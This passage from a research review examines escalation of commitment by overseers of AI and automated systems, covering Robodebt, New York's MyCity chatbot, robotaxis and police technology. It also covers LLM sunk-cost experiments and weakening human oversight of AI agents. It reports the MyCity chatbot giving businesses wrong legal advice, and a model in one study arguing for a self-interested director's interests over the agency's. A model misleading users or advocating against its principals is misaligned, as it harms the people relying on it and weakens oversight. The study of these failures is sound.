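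The field results mostly agree with experiments that use hypothetical stories, but experiments with real money sometimes disagree with both. In one real-money experiment, participants showed the reverse of the usual sunk-cost effect. *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2022) suggests that aversion to risk or to losses made them more cautious after a large investment.

One possible reason for the difference is that executives and basketball team managers are mostly spending other people's money. A person who has lost some of their own money may become careful with the rest, while an executive who continues a failing project loses little directly and avoids admitting a mistake. None of these studies tested this explanation. If it is right, overseers of AI programs will behave more like the executives than the paid participants, because the money they commit usually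 belongs to taxpayers or shareholders.

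## Case reports on deployed AI and automated systems

The evidence so far comes from students, companies, basketball teams and software projects. Inquiries, audits and news reports cover people who oversaw deployed AI or other automated systems, and can show when those people learned of a problem and what they approved next. A decision in these records counts as escalation only if the overseer knew the bad news and then kept or raised the commitment, even though the program's prospects did not justify it.

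### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits between 2015 and 2019. It applied fixed rules and used no machine learning, but few automated systems are as well documented. The Royal Commission into it heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), which reprints the commission's overview.

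The scheme took a person's earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year, and compared the result with what the person had declared each fortnight. Suppose someone earned $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the other half, truthfully declaring no income. Averaging gives

$13,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = $500 a fortnight

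for the whole year. The scheme would treat this person as having hidden $500 a fortnight while on benefits, and would demand money back unless they could show otherwise, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. Officials had reason to doubt the method before anyone approved it. A summary of the inquiry's findings, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those that staff worked out by hand.

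Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, authorised officials to develop the scheme in February 2015, and a Cabinet committee approved it in March. Government lawyers had advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and wrongly stated that officials would assess income as before. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that an official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled another department while preparing the proposal. It cleared Morrison of corrupt conduct, and in a statement quoted by AAP, an Australian news agency, he said he had followed departmental advice that was wrong. The Royal Commission had been more critical of him, finding that an earlier briefing told him the law would have to change and that he should have asked why this requirement had disappeared. The original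 approval was not escalation, because the scheme had no results yet.

The later decisions are better candidates.

| When | Bad news | What the government did next |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2015 | About 60% of people in a pilot did not respond to officials, far more than planners had assumed | Extended the scheme to two more years of earnings; a draft brief on the pilot never went to the head of the department |
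| December 2016 – January 2017 | The media reported many wrong debts and a suicide | Extended the scheme to three more years of earnings in December, then adjusted the process but kept averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advised in draft that averaging was not permissible | Left the advice in draft and continued |
| March–September 2019 | Government lawyers, then the Solicitor-General, advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt | Stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

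The 2015 extension does not meet the first condition if the ministers who approved it had not heard about the pilot. The December 2016 extension also fits poorly because of its timing. Officials had developed it earlier that year, and the governing parties had campaigned on it. Public criticism was still building in the month it was approved. The scheme had gone fully online only that September, when the department began sending 20,000 letters a week. Its staff had previously reviewed that many cases in a year.

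The strongest candidate for escalation is the decision to continue the scheme in early 2017. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, had by then seen the press reports, and the country's main welfare charity body had written to him explaining why averaging gave wrong answers. Tudge restored a manual step before staff applied averaging, but would not consider abandoning the method. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. The scheme's prospects were poor because a government may have to return money it had no legal right to collect. The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. InQueensland (2023) reports that the scheme saved $406 million, against a forecast of $4.7 billion, and cost $971 million.

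Those totals became known only later, and some of what Tudge's department told him was inaccurate. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, reported that the scheme followed the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. A minister who read the Ombudsman's report had a respectable reason to continue, so the argument that ministers escalated their commitment is strongest for the first three months of 2017.

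The pattern of escalation is stronger, and lasts longer, among the officials who ran Australia's Robodebt scheme. Members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly set aside debts because income averaging could not prove that people owed them. The department corrected those individual cases but kept using averaging. It also hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help fix the scheme but never took delivery of the firm's critical report.

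The record supports several explanations. The Royal Commission found that Tudge wanted the government to "save face" after he publicly championed the scheme. He had inherited it, so his public support may have committed him more than any part in the original approval. He also believed the Cabinet decision bound him. In the department, the savings promised in the budget meant that stopping was "never an option", which fits the organisational explanation. Deception explains much of the rest, though the officials who hid the legal problem may themselves have been escalating their commitment.

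Two Federal Court cases finally forced the government to change Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that proposals go to Cabinet with legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and that the government consider a body to audit automated decisions. Both measures would get bad news to people who can act on it, but wouldn't stop an overseer from escalating after receiving it.

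### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In March 2024 the news outlets The Markup and THE CITY showed that the chatbot wrongly told businesses they could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and told landlords they could reject tenants with housing vouchers. Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the problems within days but kept the chatbot online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* quotes him promising "the best chatbot system on the globe". His chief adviser compared it to MapQuest, an early online map service that improved with time. The city added a warning not to treat the answers as professional advice, but the chatbot still told reporters they could use it for that.

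About a year later, in March 2025, the city expanded the chatbot to cover information from 311, its general help service, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The administration knew the bad news and raised its commitment, which meets the first two conditions if the mayor and the technology office count as one overseer. It is not clear that Adams himself approved the expansion.

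Whether the prospects justified the expansion depends partly on how often the chatbot was right, which the auditors and the technology office disputed. The office reported accuracy above 95%. The auditors recalculated it as a share of all questions asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. Users asked about 2,200 questions that July and August. If the recalculated range held for both months, between

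2,200 × 7.3% ≈ 160 and 2,200 × 15.2% ≈ 330

of those questions did not get an accurate answer. The auditors also reported that 50 of 70 user ratings were negative, but users rated only about 3% of answers, and people with a complaint are probably more likely to leave a rating. The office's own figure for negative feedback, about 2.25%, counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied. Neither number is a good estimate of how many people the chatbot failed.

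An error rate of this size might be acceptable for questions about rubbish collection but not employment law. Adams defended the chatbot by saying it needed real use to improve, which is an argument from option value. But the city could have tested it on staff, or withdrawn it from legal topics, without making business owners bear the consequences of its mistakes. The office also had no plan to end the "beta" test, so the chatbot had no deadline for becoming good enough. Adner and Levinthal's objection to investments without a defined point of abandonment applies here.

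Reports about the chatbot's cost are easy to misread because some figures are for the whole MyCity portal, which was meant to let residents apply for all city services in one place. Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams in January 2026, put the chatbot's cost at about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) adds that building its foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000. Its upkeep costs are unclear. The audit's figure of more than $100 million and the technology office's request for another $81 million were both for the portal.

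Further spending on the portal could be a separate case of escalation. The auditors called the portal a poor return on investment and recommended a review of whether to continue, change or end it. The office disagreed with all seven of their recommendations, though it said it would welcome a review with the new administration. The $100 million is a sunk cost, so the case for spending the next $81 million depends on what it would buy, and the auditors described some of the planned additions as unspecified. People were using one part of the portal, a childcare service that had received 140,760 applications.

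Mamdani announced the chatbot's closure while discussing a $12 billion budget gap, and the city had taken it offline by 4 February 2026. He acknowledged that the saving, about 0.004% of the gap, could not close it. He had no earlier approval to defend and was blaming Adams for the city's finances, so self-justification and career concerns both predict that he would find stopping easier than Adams did. His decision does not prove that Adams had escalated, because a newer model might have fixed the chatbot's answers cheaply.

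### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built Smart Check, a machine-learning model that scored applications for welfare benefits and flagged those that staff should investigate for errors or fraud. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* gained access to the system and published its history in 2025. The first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people, and the developers adjusted the training data to correct this. In a 2023 trial on real applications, the revised model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it did no better than caseworkers overall. The city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city executive responsible for welfare, ended the project in November 2023.

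The Amsterdam case was not escalation, because the overseer's commitment fell after hearing the bad news. It differs most from Robodebt at the pilot stage. Both pilots went badly, but Amsterdam's results went to the politician who could stop the project, while the Australian department held back its draft brief.

Stopping was also easier in Amsterdam. Caseworkers still chose which applications to investigate, so ending the pilot left no gap in the service, and the city did not depend on large savings from the model. Continuing would have been politically dangerous because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. A politician worried about their career would have had good reason to drop a welfare-fraud model that showed any bias, whatever its prospects.

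The city may even have stopped too early. Caseworkers make mistakes and have biases too, and the forward-looking test compares the model with them rather than with a perfect system. A pilot of a few months also covers few applicants in each group, so chance may explain some of the reversal in bias. But the developers had already tried to correct the bias once, which was a reason to expect less from another attempt.

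### Cruise and Waymo in California

On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless taxi rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire department had recorded 55 incidents that year in which robotaxis interfered with its work, and its chief had urged the commission not to expand the service. John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer who voted in favour, acknowledged that the commissioners did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers.

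Within about a week of the vote, a group of Cruise cars had blocked a street and another Cruise car had collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits to operate driverless cars, asked Cruise to halve its fleet. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented information about them. The DMV also said Cruise had not initially shown it the footage of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video at meetings with regulators, but connection problems had interrupted it and staff had not pointed out the dragging.

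The August vote meets the first two conditions, since the commissioners had heard the complaints and then approved an expansion. The third is much harder to establish. Most complaints were about cars getting in the way, which the commissioners could reasonably have expected the companies to fix. They could also have approved a smaller expansion while they collected the missing data, which would have carried less risk and still let them approve a larger one later.

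The commissioners gave Waymo and Cruise the same permission in the same vote, with similar gaps in their evidence about each company. Judged by what happened next, they were wrong about Cruise and right about Waymo. Calling the Cruise approval escalation because of the October accident therefore requires an explanation of why the Waymo approval was not escalation too.

The DMV quickly reversed course, suspending Cruise's permits less than eleven weeks after the August vote. Prospect theory suggests that a regulator may tolerate too much risk once people rely on a service, but Cruise's service was small, Waymo offered an alternative, and the accident was shocking. The DMV also hadn't taken part in the vote, so it had no decision of its own from that day to defend.

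*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (*Fortune*, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

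If that figure applied on freeways, the ban would make travel more dangerous whenever passengers switched to human drivers. Waymo's cars would have 18 injury crashes for every 100 that human drivers had, so their relative risk on freeways would need to be

100 ÷ 18 ≈ 5.6 times

as high as their average before human drivers were as safe. But the average says little about a rare fault at high speed. A car that drives into a construction zone could kill several workers, and many years of safe driving on city streets would not have revealed the problem. The state's decision could therefore be premature stopping or reasonable caution, depending on how quickly Waymo could fix the fault. Restricting the ban to freeways at least limited the cost of being wrong.

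### Votes on police technology

American city councils regularly vote on whether to keep automated police systems, and in 2026 some kept them while others did not. On 30 June, Detroit's council voted 5–4 to renew ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire and alerts police. WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026) gives the price as $2.1 million. Osborne and Herak (2026), in *Detroit City Council renews ShotSpotter after emotional testimony, heated council debate*, describe the renewal as a nine-month extension.

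Opponents pointed to the lack of data showing that the system worked, and supporters to a wounded person whom police found because of an alert when nobody had called 911. Such an example deserves some weight. If the council valued a life saved at $10 million, the system would pay for itself by saving

$2.1 million ÷ $10 million = 0.21

lives in nine months, or about one every three and a half years, ignoring the cost of false alarms. The council had no reliable estimate of how many lives the system saved, so the renewal cannot meet the third condition. The short extension gave it time to get one. Council President James Tate, who had supported ShotSpotter in the past, voted against renewal because the company would not negotiate the price, so earlier support did not bind everyone.

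*Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that on 2 December the Phoenix council voted 8–1 to spend up to $6.1 million over five years on FireFLY, a system that uses machine learning to classify sounds that may be gunshots. The city already owns 291 sensors, and the money pays for a subscription to keep using them. The purchase price of the sensors is a sunk cost, but owning them is a legitimate advantage because the city doesn't have to buy new equipment.

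There is little evidence on whether FireFLY works. One 2026 review found that gunshot detectors had not consistently reduced crime, and another found no evidence that they improve public safety, but most of the studies reviewed were of ShotSpotter. Phoenix police say that FireFLY cut response times in the areas it covers from 18 minutes to 12. A police commander told Buchanan that crime had also fallen there, but that too many other things had changed to credit the system. Renewing under this much uncertainty is not necessarily escalation, although a shorter contract with a proper evaluation would have been easier to defend than a five-year one.

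On 16 November, San Diego's council voted to end the use of Flock Safety's automated licence-plate cameras, five months after a majority had voted to keep them. *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026) is a report by the local broadcaster KPBS, reposted by the local advocacy group PANA. Councilman Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the cameras several times, withdrew his support in October, citing immigrant families' fear that the federal government was using them. Another supporter, Raul Campillo, followed in November after reports that police had used the cameras to track one of their own officers and a civilian. Mayor Todd Gloria, who in October had equated limits on the cameras with helping criminals, promised not to veto the decision.

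These reversals show that people who have repeatedly approved a system can still turn against it. But they are weak evidence against self-justification, because the scandal let council members change their votes without admitting that their earlier votes were mistakes. Campillo called the cameras a proven tool but said his support had "never been unconditional". Career concerns would also predict a reversal, since the failure was already public and continuing had become unpopular. Hindmon and Rusch (2026), in *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*, link the vote to worries about privacy and police abuse. The council's reasons had little to do with whether the cameras solved crimes, so the vote is little guide to how its members would respond to poor performance.

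A city ordinance requires a yearly review of surveillance technology, at which council members can change or cancel their approval, and the council president brought the 2026 review forward from December. Some cities have ended a surveillance program and later approved or sought another. Before San Diego approved the Flock cameras in 2023, it had ended a $30 million streetlight-camera program after public opposition, as PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026) recounts. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in 2024, but in November 2026 its council gave the city's procurement chief 30 days to award a contract for a replacement or explain the delay, as Lum (2026) reports in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*.

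### Why failures that continued dominate the record

People mostly investigate programs that continued and then failed badly. They seldom investigate programs that officials rightly kept after a bad start or quietly closed. Escalation will therefore be far more common in a collection of case reports than among deployed programs as a whole.

Suppose 200 automated programs produce bad early results. Overseers stop 100 and continue the other 100. Continuing is justified by the prospects of 70 of those programs, but not by the prospects of the other 30. Later, 20% of the justified programs and 80% of the unjustified ones fail in public, and investigators examine half of those failures.

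| What the overseer did | Programs | Public failures | Investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Continued with good reason | 70 | 14 | 7 |
| Escalated | 30 | 24 | 12 |

A reader of all 19 investigations would find that overseers continued after bad news in every case and escalated in 12 (63%). But among all 200 programs with bad early results, overseers escalated in 30 (15%). With hindsight, the reader might also mistake the other seven cases for escalation.

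Selection also makes it hard to learn the causes of escalation from these reports. Investigators often find that someone ignored a warning. But 56 of the 70 justified programs in the example avoided public failure, and their files may contain ignored warnings too. To find out whether ignoring warnings leads to failure, a researcher would have to read those files as well.

Politics affects which failures people investigate. A new government set up the Robodebt inquiry after defeating the one that had run the scheme, and MyCity's problems gave Mamdani a convenient example of his predecessor's waste. This does not make the findings wrong, but governments are less likely to order a thorough inquiry into programs they still support. Selection also affects the few reports on programs that were stopped. Smart Check is well known partly because Amsterdam gave journalists access to it, which a city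 embarrassed by its decision might have refused to do.

Researchers could avoid much of this problem by choosing cases at the time of a decision, before anyone knows how the program will turn out. Council votes on police technology would suit this well. A researcher could collect every renewal vote in a given year, record the evidence members had received, and ask independent experts to judge each system's prospects from that evidence alone. Because councils record how each member votes, the researcher could also compare members who approved the original contract with those who joined later. The comparison would have to account for party and changes in public opinion, and the study would miss contracts that renew without a vote.

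## Experiments on AI as adviser to the decision-maker

An overseer deciding whether to expand an AI program can ask an AI model for advice. A manager at the benefits agency might give a model the chatbot's test results and ask whether to spend the $3 million, or have it draft the recommendation to the board. The advice might reduce escalation, because the model did not approve the program and has no career to protect. It might also increase escalation if the model repeats the optimism in the agency's documents or helps the manager argue for a decision already made.

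People with failing projects listen to human advisers. *The impact of biased information and corresponding meta-information on escalating commitment* (Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports three experiments on expert advice. In the first, decision-makers put more into a failing project when experts recommended continuing and less when experts recommended withdrawing. In the second, a warning that the experts might be biased weakened their influence. In the third, decision-makers relied less on the advice when it was clear that the experts were trying to manipulate them, but they still could not ignore it completely.

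If the same is true of AI advice, its effect on escalation depends mainly on what the model recommends. Warning decision-makers that the chatbot's supplier also built the advising model would probably not cancel the influence of a recommendation to expand.

### An AI model in Staw's task

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested what a model recommends and chooses after bad news. They ran Staw's investment task, or variations on it, 6,500 times on o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. In the first 2,000 trials, the model acted alone. The table shows how much of the $20 million it gave, on average, to the division that had received the first investment.

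| Who made the first choice | After failure | After success |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

Staw's students gave a failing division $13.0 million when they had chosen it themselves, almost three times as much as the model did. Responsibility for the first choice slightly lowered the model's investment after failure, whereas it had raised the students'. But when the model was responsible, the researchers also told it that senior management was watching and that its job depended on sound judgement. That threat may have made the model more cautious, regardless of who had made the first choice.

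Barkett and colleagues call the model's behaviour "rational divestment". It differed from the pattern Staw found, but Staw's task has no right answer, so moving money out of a failing division was not necessarily the better decision.

In the next 2,000 trials, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment and now proposed a plan for the $20 million.

| Result of the first investment | Vice-president's plan | Model endorsed the plan |
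|---|---|---|
| Failure | Reinvest in the same division | 0% |
| Failure | Move to the other division | 12.6% |
| Success | Reinvest in the same division | 5.6% |
| Success | Move to the other division | 85.8% |

The model never endorsed reinvestment after failure in 500 trials, but it also rejected 87.4% of the plans to move the money elsewhere. An adviser that objects to almost any plan after bad news will not escalate, but it gives the overseer little help in choosing what to do.

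The results after success are harder to explain. The model usually endorsed taking money away from a recovering division, although it had given such a division about 72% of the budget when acting alone. It may have been reacting to the wording of the plans, or the researchers' scoring may have been faulty. The researchers also report that the model supported escalation in 26% of the trials, but in 492 of those 520 trials it endorsed moving the money, not reinvesting it.

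In the third study, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages after a failed investment. When one copy made the decision and the other only advised, the pair escalated in 115 of 249 trials (46.2%). When they decided as equals, they escalated in 249 of 251 (99.2%). If this is right, an agency that asked several models to agree on a recommendation could get a worse answer than it would from one model.

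But the published figures do not fit together. The paper gives the average share of money that went to consumer products as 46.2% in the first group and 99.2% in the second, the same as the escalation rates, and as 48.7% overall. Averages of 46.2% and 99.2% would give an overall figure of

(249 × 46.2% + 251 × 99.2%) ÷ 500 ≈ 72.8%.

The researchers probably copied the escalation rates into the wrong column. A more important discrepancy is that they write that, if the groups had not differed, there would have been escalation in about 68 trials in each group. With 364 escalations in total, the number should be about 182, and 68 is the expected number of trials without escalation. This may be a slip in the text, but if the labels were reversed in the analysis, the pairs of equals almost never escalated. The researchers posted their results online, so others can check, but until someone does,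 the 99.2% is a poor basis for any decision.

In the last 2,000 trials, the model played a finance executive who had championed one division for more than 20 years. That division was declining while another was improving. The executive's stock options depended on the declining division. The executive was also going through a divorce, paying for a child's college education and at risk of losing the job. On average, the model gave the declining division 69% of a $50 million budget.

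This study had no control group, so it cannot show which part of the scenario caused the result, or whether the model would have divided the money differently without personal stakes. The prompt also asked the model to weigh sunk costs and reputation. An executive with these stock options might gain personally by favouring the declining division, much as the manager described by Kanodia and colleagues gains by hiding a failure. The model may therefore have realistically portrayed a self-interested manager without misjudging either division.

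The evidence is weaker than the large number of trials suggests. At least a quarter of the answers in the last study were exactly 64.61%, and another quarter were exactly 83.60%. Running one prompt 2,000 times shows how consistently one model answers it, but is weak evidence of how other models would answer or how the same model would answer other prompts. The study still gives an agency some reason to be careful when it asks a model to write as the director of a struggling program, because the model may argue for the director's interests instead of the agency's.

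### Whether newer models escalate

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these four studies on the newer models that have replaced o4-mini. Researchers have tested other models for related effects, with mixed results. *CogBias* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which models recommended continuing failing projects once the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even when stopping had the higher expected value.

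Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. Bose compared the model's decisions about whether to continue a project when the prompt did and didn't mention earlier spending, using 12 versions of the task with about 160 answers each. Mentioning the spending never changed how often the model chose to continue by more than two percentage points, compared with about 35 in people. Telling the model that it was in a sunk-cost experiment made no difference either, which is a useful check because models are trained on accounts of famous experiments and may reproduce the expected result. In the same research project, the model went along with a group's obviously wrong answers 83% of the time when the prompt named the conformity experiment, and never when it did not.

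Bose stated in the prompts that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project would be more cost-effective. An overseer rarely has this information and would want the adviser to work out the prospects from a file of mixed results.

Two experiments came closer to this by leaving models to discover that they should change course. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that in a game about filling nets, GPT-5 stuck with its goals more than people did and filled fewer nets as a result. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people. The human data were public, so some models' training data may have included them.

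Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had models answer questions by searching a small collection of invented documents. Before each search, the researchers inserted a record of ten earlier steps, which either followed a trail that did not lead to the answer or covered unrelated documents in the same amount of text. They then measured how often each model switched to a productive line of search.

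Eight of the nine models switched less often after the dead end. The rate fell by 15 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and 5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, though both still switched in most trials. Qwen3-Next's rate fell much further, from 87% to 23.5%. Describing the earlier work as the model's own rather than a previous assistant's made no detectable difference, so the models showed no sign of a responsibility effect. The content of the record was enough to keep some of them from switching.

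These models were searching for facts, not advising on investments, so applying the result to expansion decisions is an inference. An agency might give a model two years of memos about repairing its chatbot and ask what to do next. The model could suggest another repair because the memos discuss little else, even though it has no earlier decision to defend. The agency could at least introduce the alternative by asking the model to compare another repair with shutting down the chatbot.

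### How managers use AI advice

Even a model that gives good advice can worsen decisions if people use it to gain confidence or avoid blame. Most experiments on this study single outputs, such as one forecast or recommendation. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, in which people correct or stop single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which they use results from many cases to change the system. They treat enforcing rules and contracts as a third layer. Deciding whether to expand a program is closest to systemic oversight, because the decision should depend on how the program has performed overall.

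In the experiment most relevant to expansion decisions, more than 300 managers and executives looked at a chart of Nvidia's share price and predicted the price one month ahead (Çelebi 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). Some then consulted ChatGPT and others talked in small groups before everyone made a second prediction. The ChatGPT group raised its predictions by an average of $5.11 and became less accurate, while the discussion group lowered its predictions by an average of $2.20 and became more accurate. ChatGPT users were also more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

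Greater optimism of this kind could lead the benefits agency to expand its chatbot, since a small rise in its estimate of the chance of success could be enough. But the experiment covered one stock over one month, and the model had no live market data. If the price had risen sharply that month, the more optimistic group might have been more accurate. No group reconsidered without advice, so the experiment compares ChatGPT with colleagues but cannot show its effect relative to no advice.

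Organisations can also push staff into following AI advice. In a laboratory experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, decision-makers either followed an AI recommendation or used their own judgement, and managers then set their bonuses. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) reports that managers gave smaller bonuses to people who overrode the AI, even when doing so led to a better decision. A press release distributed by ResponseSource adds that the researchers varied whether managers could see all of the AI's recommendations, one or none, but it does not give the size of the difference in bonuses.

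This experiment concerns single outputs, but such penalties could also distort the evidence used to decide whether to expand a program. Suppose an AI tool drafts 1,000 decisions on benefit claims and gets 100 wrong, and staff notice 60 of the mistakes. If they corrected all 60, the agency would record an override rate of 6%. If fear of a smaller bonus led them to correct only 20, the rate would be 2%, and the tool would look much more reliable than it is. An overseer who expanded the program because of that figure would be acting on misleading information rather than escalating commitment.

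Managers may also follow advice so that they have someone to blame. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch asked 143 managers to plan production of walking aids using a deliberately poor sales forecast from either a human marketing expert or an AI system. Anyone whose final forecast missed by more than 10% had to justify it in writing, but the researchers excused some managers if they left the adviser's forecast unchanged. The table shows how much managers changed the forecast on average.

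| Adviser | No excuse available | Excused if they left the forecast unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| AI system | 5.2% | 6.0% |

With the human expert, managers corrected the poor forecast less when they could avoid having to justify themselves. With the AI system, only managers who felt comfortable interacting with such systems did this. The researchers used that comfort as a measure of the AI's social competence. Among the managers who could use the AI as an excuse, those who saw it as more socially competent made final forecasts that were off by about 19%, compared with 16% for the rest. That comparison included only 33 managers, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

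Conversational models probably seem more socially competent than the forecasting system in this experiment, so managers may be more willing to share blame with them. An executive who wants to expand a failing program could then cite a model's recommendation to deflect blame. This would extend the career explanation for escalation, but Aschauer and colleagues studied a single production forecast, in which managers had no earlier investment to defend.

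How a company describes its AI may also affect how closely managers check its work. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports on a randomised experiment published in July 2026 by Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at Boston Consulting Group. Managers reviewed an AI agent's work less carefully when they thought of the agent as a colleague instead of software. The experiment again concerns single outputs, but poor checking leaves an overseer with less reliable results for judging the program.

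A more direct test would give managers a failing project and randomly assign half of them to receive AI advice. *The Role of AI Agents for De-Escalating Commitment in Digital Innovation Projects* (Marx, Ampel and Lazarine, 2021) proposed such an experiment, which would also measure how much managers relied on the advice and how familiar they were with AI. To be useful for expansion decisions, the experiment would need to include projects that deserve to continue, because an adviser that always recommended stopping would reduce escalation but also end good projects too early.

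### Whether supervising AI weakens the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An AI agent repeatedly asks a person for permission as it works through the steps of a task, and after approving enough requests, people stop reading them closely. The agent also produces plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can follow, so the supervisor loses track of what it is doing. With less practice at the task itself, supervisors may no longer recognise mistakes, and newcomers may never learn to.

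According to Knowledge at Wharton, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that motivating people to oversee AI can become harder and more expensive as its failures become rarer. One reason is that a reviewer who is rewarded for each error found needs a larger reward when there are fewer errors to find. If checking an answer takes effort worth $1 to the reviewer, the reward must be at least $20 to make checking worthwhile when one answer in 20 is wrong, and at least $1,000 when one in 1,000 is wrong.

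Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on decades of automation research, newer studies, and workers' own accounts of using AI. They did not run an experiment, and their argument does not establish how quickly people lose these abilities or how much worse their decisions become. It also applies most directly to people who approve an agent's actions one at a time. A board that votes on an expansion twice a year will not tire of approving in the same way, and daily supervision does not weaken the skills the board needs, such as judging an evaluation or comparing costs.

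The board still depends on the people who check the program's answers each day. If they miss more errors each year, the program's record will improve even when its answers do not, and the case for expansion will look stronger to the board. A board that relies on another AI model to summarise the record will have the same problem unless the model can check the answers against an independent source.

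Lost skills also make it more expensive to stop. Suppose the benefits agency would be $0.5 million better off over the next few years with telephone staff than with its chatbot, but the staff have forgotten the rules and retraining them would cost $0.8 million. Keeping the chatbot is now better by $0.3 million, although switching back would have been better while the staff still knew the rules. The retraining cost is a reason to keep the chatbot where staff have already lost their skills, but not to expand it to other offices, where it could create the same cost.

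## Tests of replacing or rotating the decision-maker

If the people who approved a program are the most likely to cling to it, an organisation could let someone else decide whether to continue. Writers on escalation have recommended this since the 1980s, but they often treat three different arrangements as one. In succession, a new overseer takes over a program that is already running, and the change is often unplanned. In separate approval, the organisation decides from the start that one person will launch the program and another will judge whether it continues. In scheduled rotation, people change posts on dates they know in advance.

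The arrangements differ in whether the decision-maker knows about the change in advance. If the director of the benefits chatbot leaves unexpectedly, a successor may judge the chatbot with less attachment, but the old director had no reason to report its faults sooner. A director who knows that a separate board will decide on expansion, or that a successor will arrive in three years, may change what they forecast and report long before anyone new sees it. Their reports could become more or less honest, so evidence for one arrangement is not evidence for the others.

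### Succession

Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, studied turnover among senior managers at 132 California banks over nine years. A bank sets money aside (a provision) when it expects some borrowers not to repay, and it writes a loan off when it gives up on recovering the money. Executives who made bad loans may put off both steps. In the study, departures of senior managers predicted both provisions and write-offs, but neither predicted departures, so managers do not seem to have been dismissed over losses the banks had already recognised.

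This fits the responsibility effect, but it has other possible explanations. Owners or regulators who had lost patience with a bank could have forced out its managers and also demanded a more honest account of its loans. New executives also gain from recognising losses early, while they can still blame their predecessors. If a new executive writes off $10 million of loans and borrowers later repay $4 million, that repayment improves the bank's results later in the executive's tenure.

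Guenzel's study of takeovers comes closer to isolating the effect, because some buyers paid more than others by chance. Paying more delayed the later sale of the acquired business, but only about half as much once the chief executive responsible for the takeover had left.

Barton and colleagues compared original decision-makers with successors on a choice that has a right answer. They asked 123 employees of an international engineering firm to imagine running a division that had set aside $100,000 to win a $1 million sale. The division had spent $60,000 of it, and the sale now seemed likely to go to a competitor. Spending the other $40,000 gave a 20% chance of recovering the whole $100,000, so continuing was worth

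0.2 × $100,000 − $40,000 = −$20,000.

Half of the employees read that they had authorised the spending themselves, and the other half read that a predecessor had. The researchers also told some employees that the decision to authorise it had shown good judgement, and others that it had shown poor judgement. The table shows how many chose to continue.

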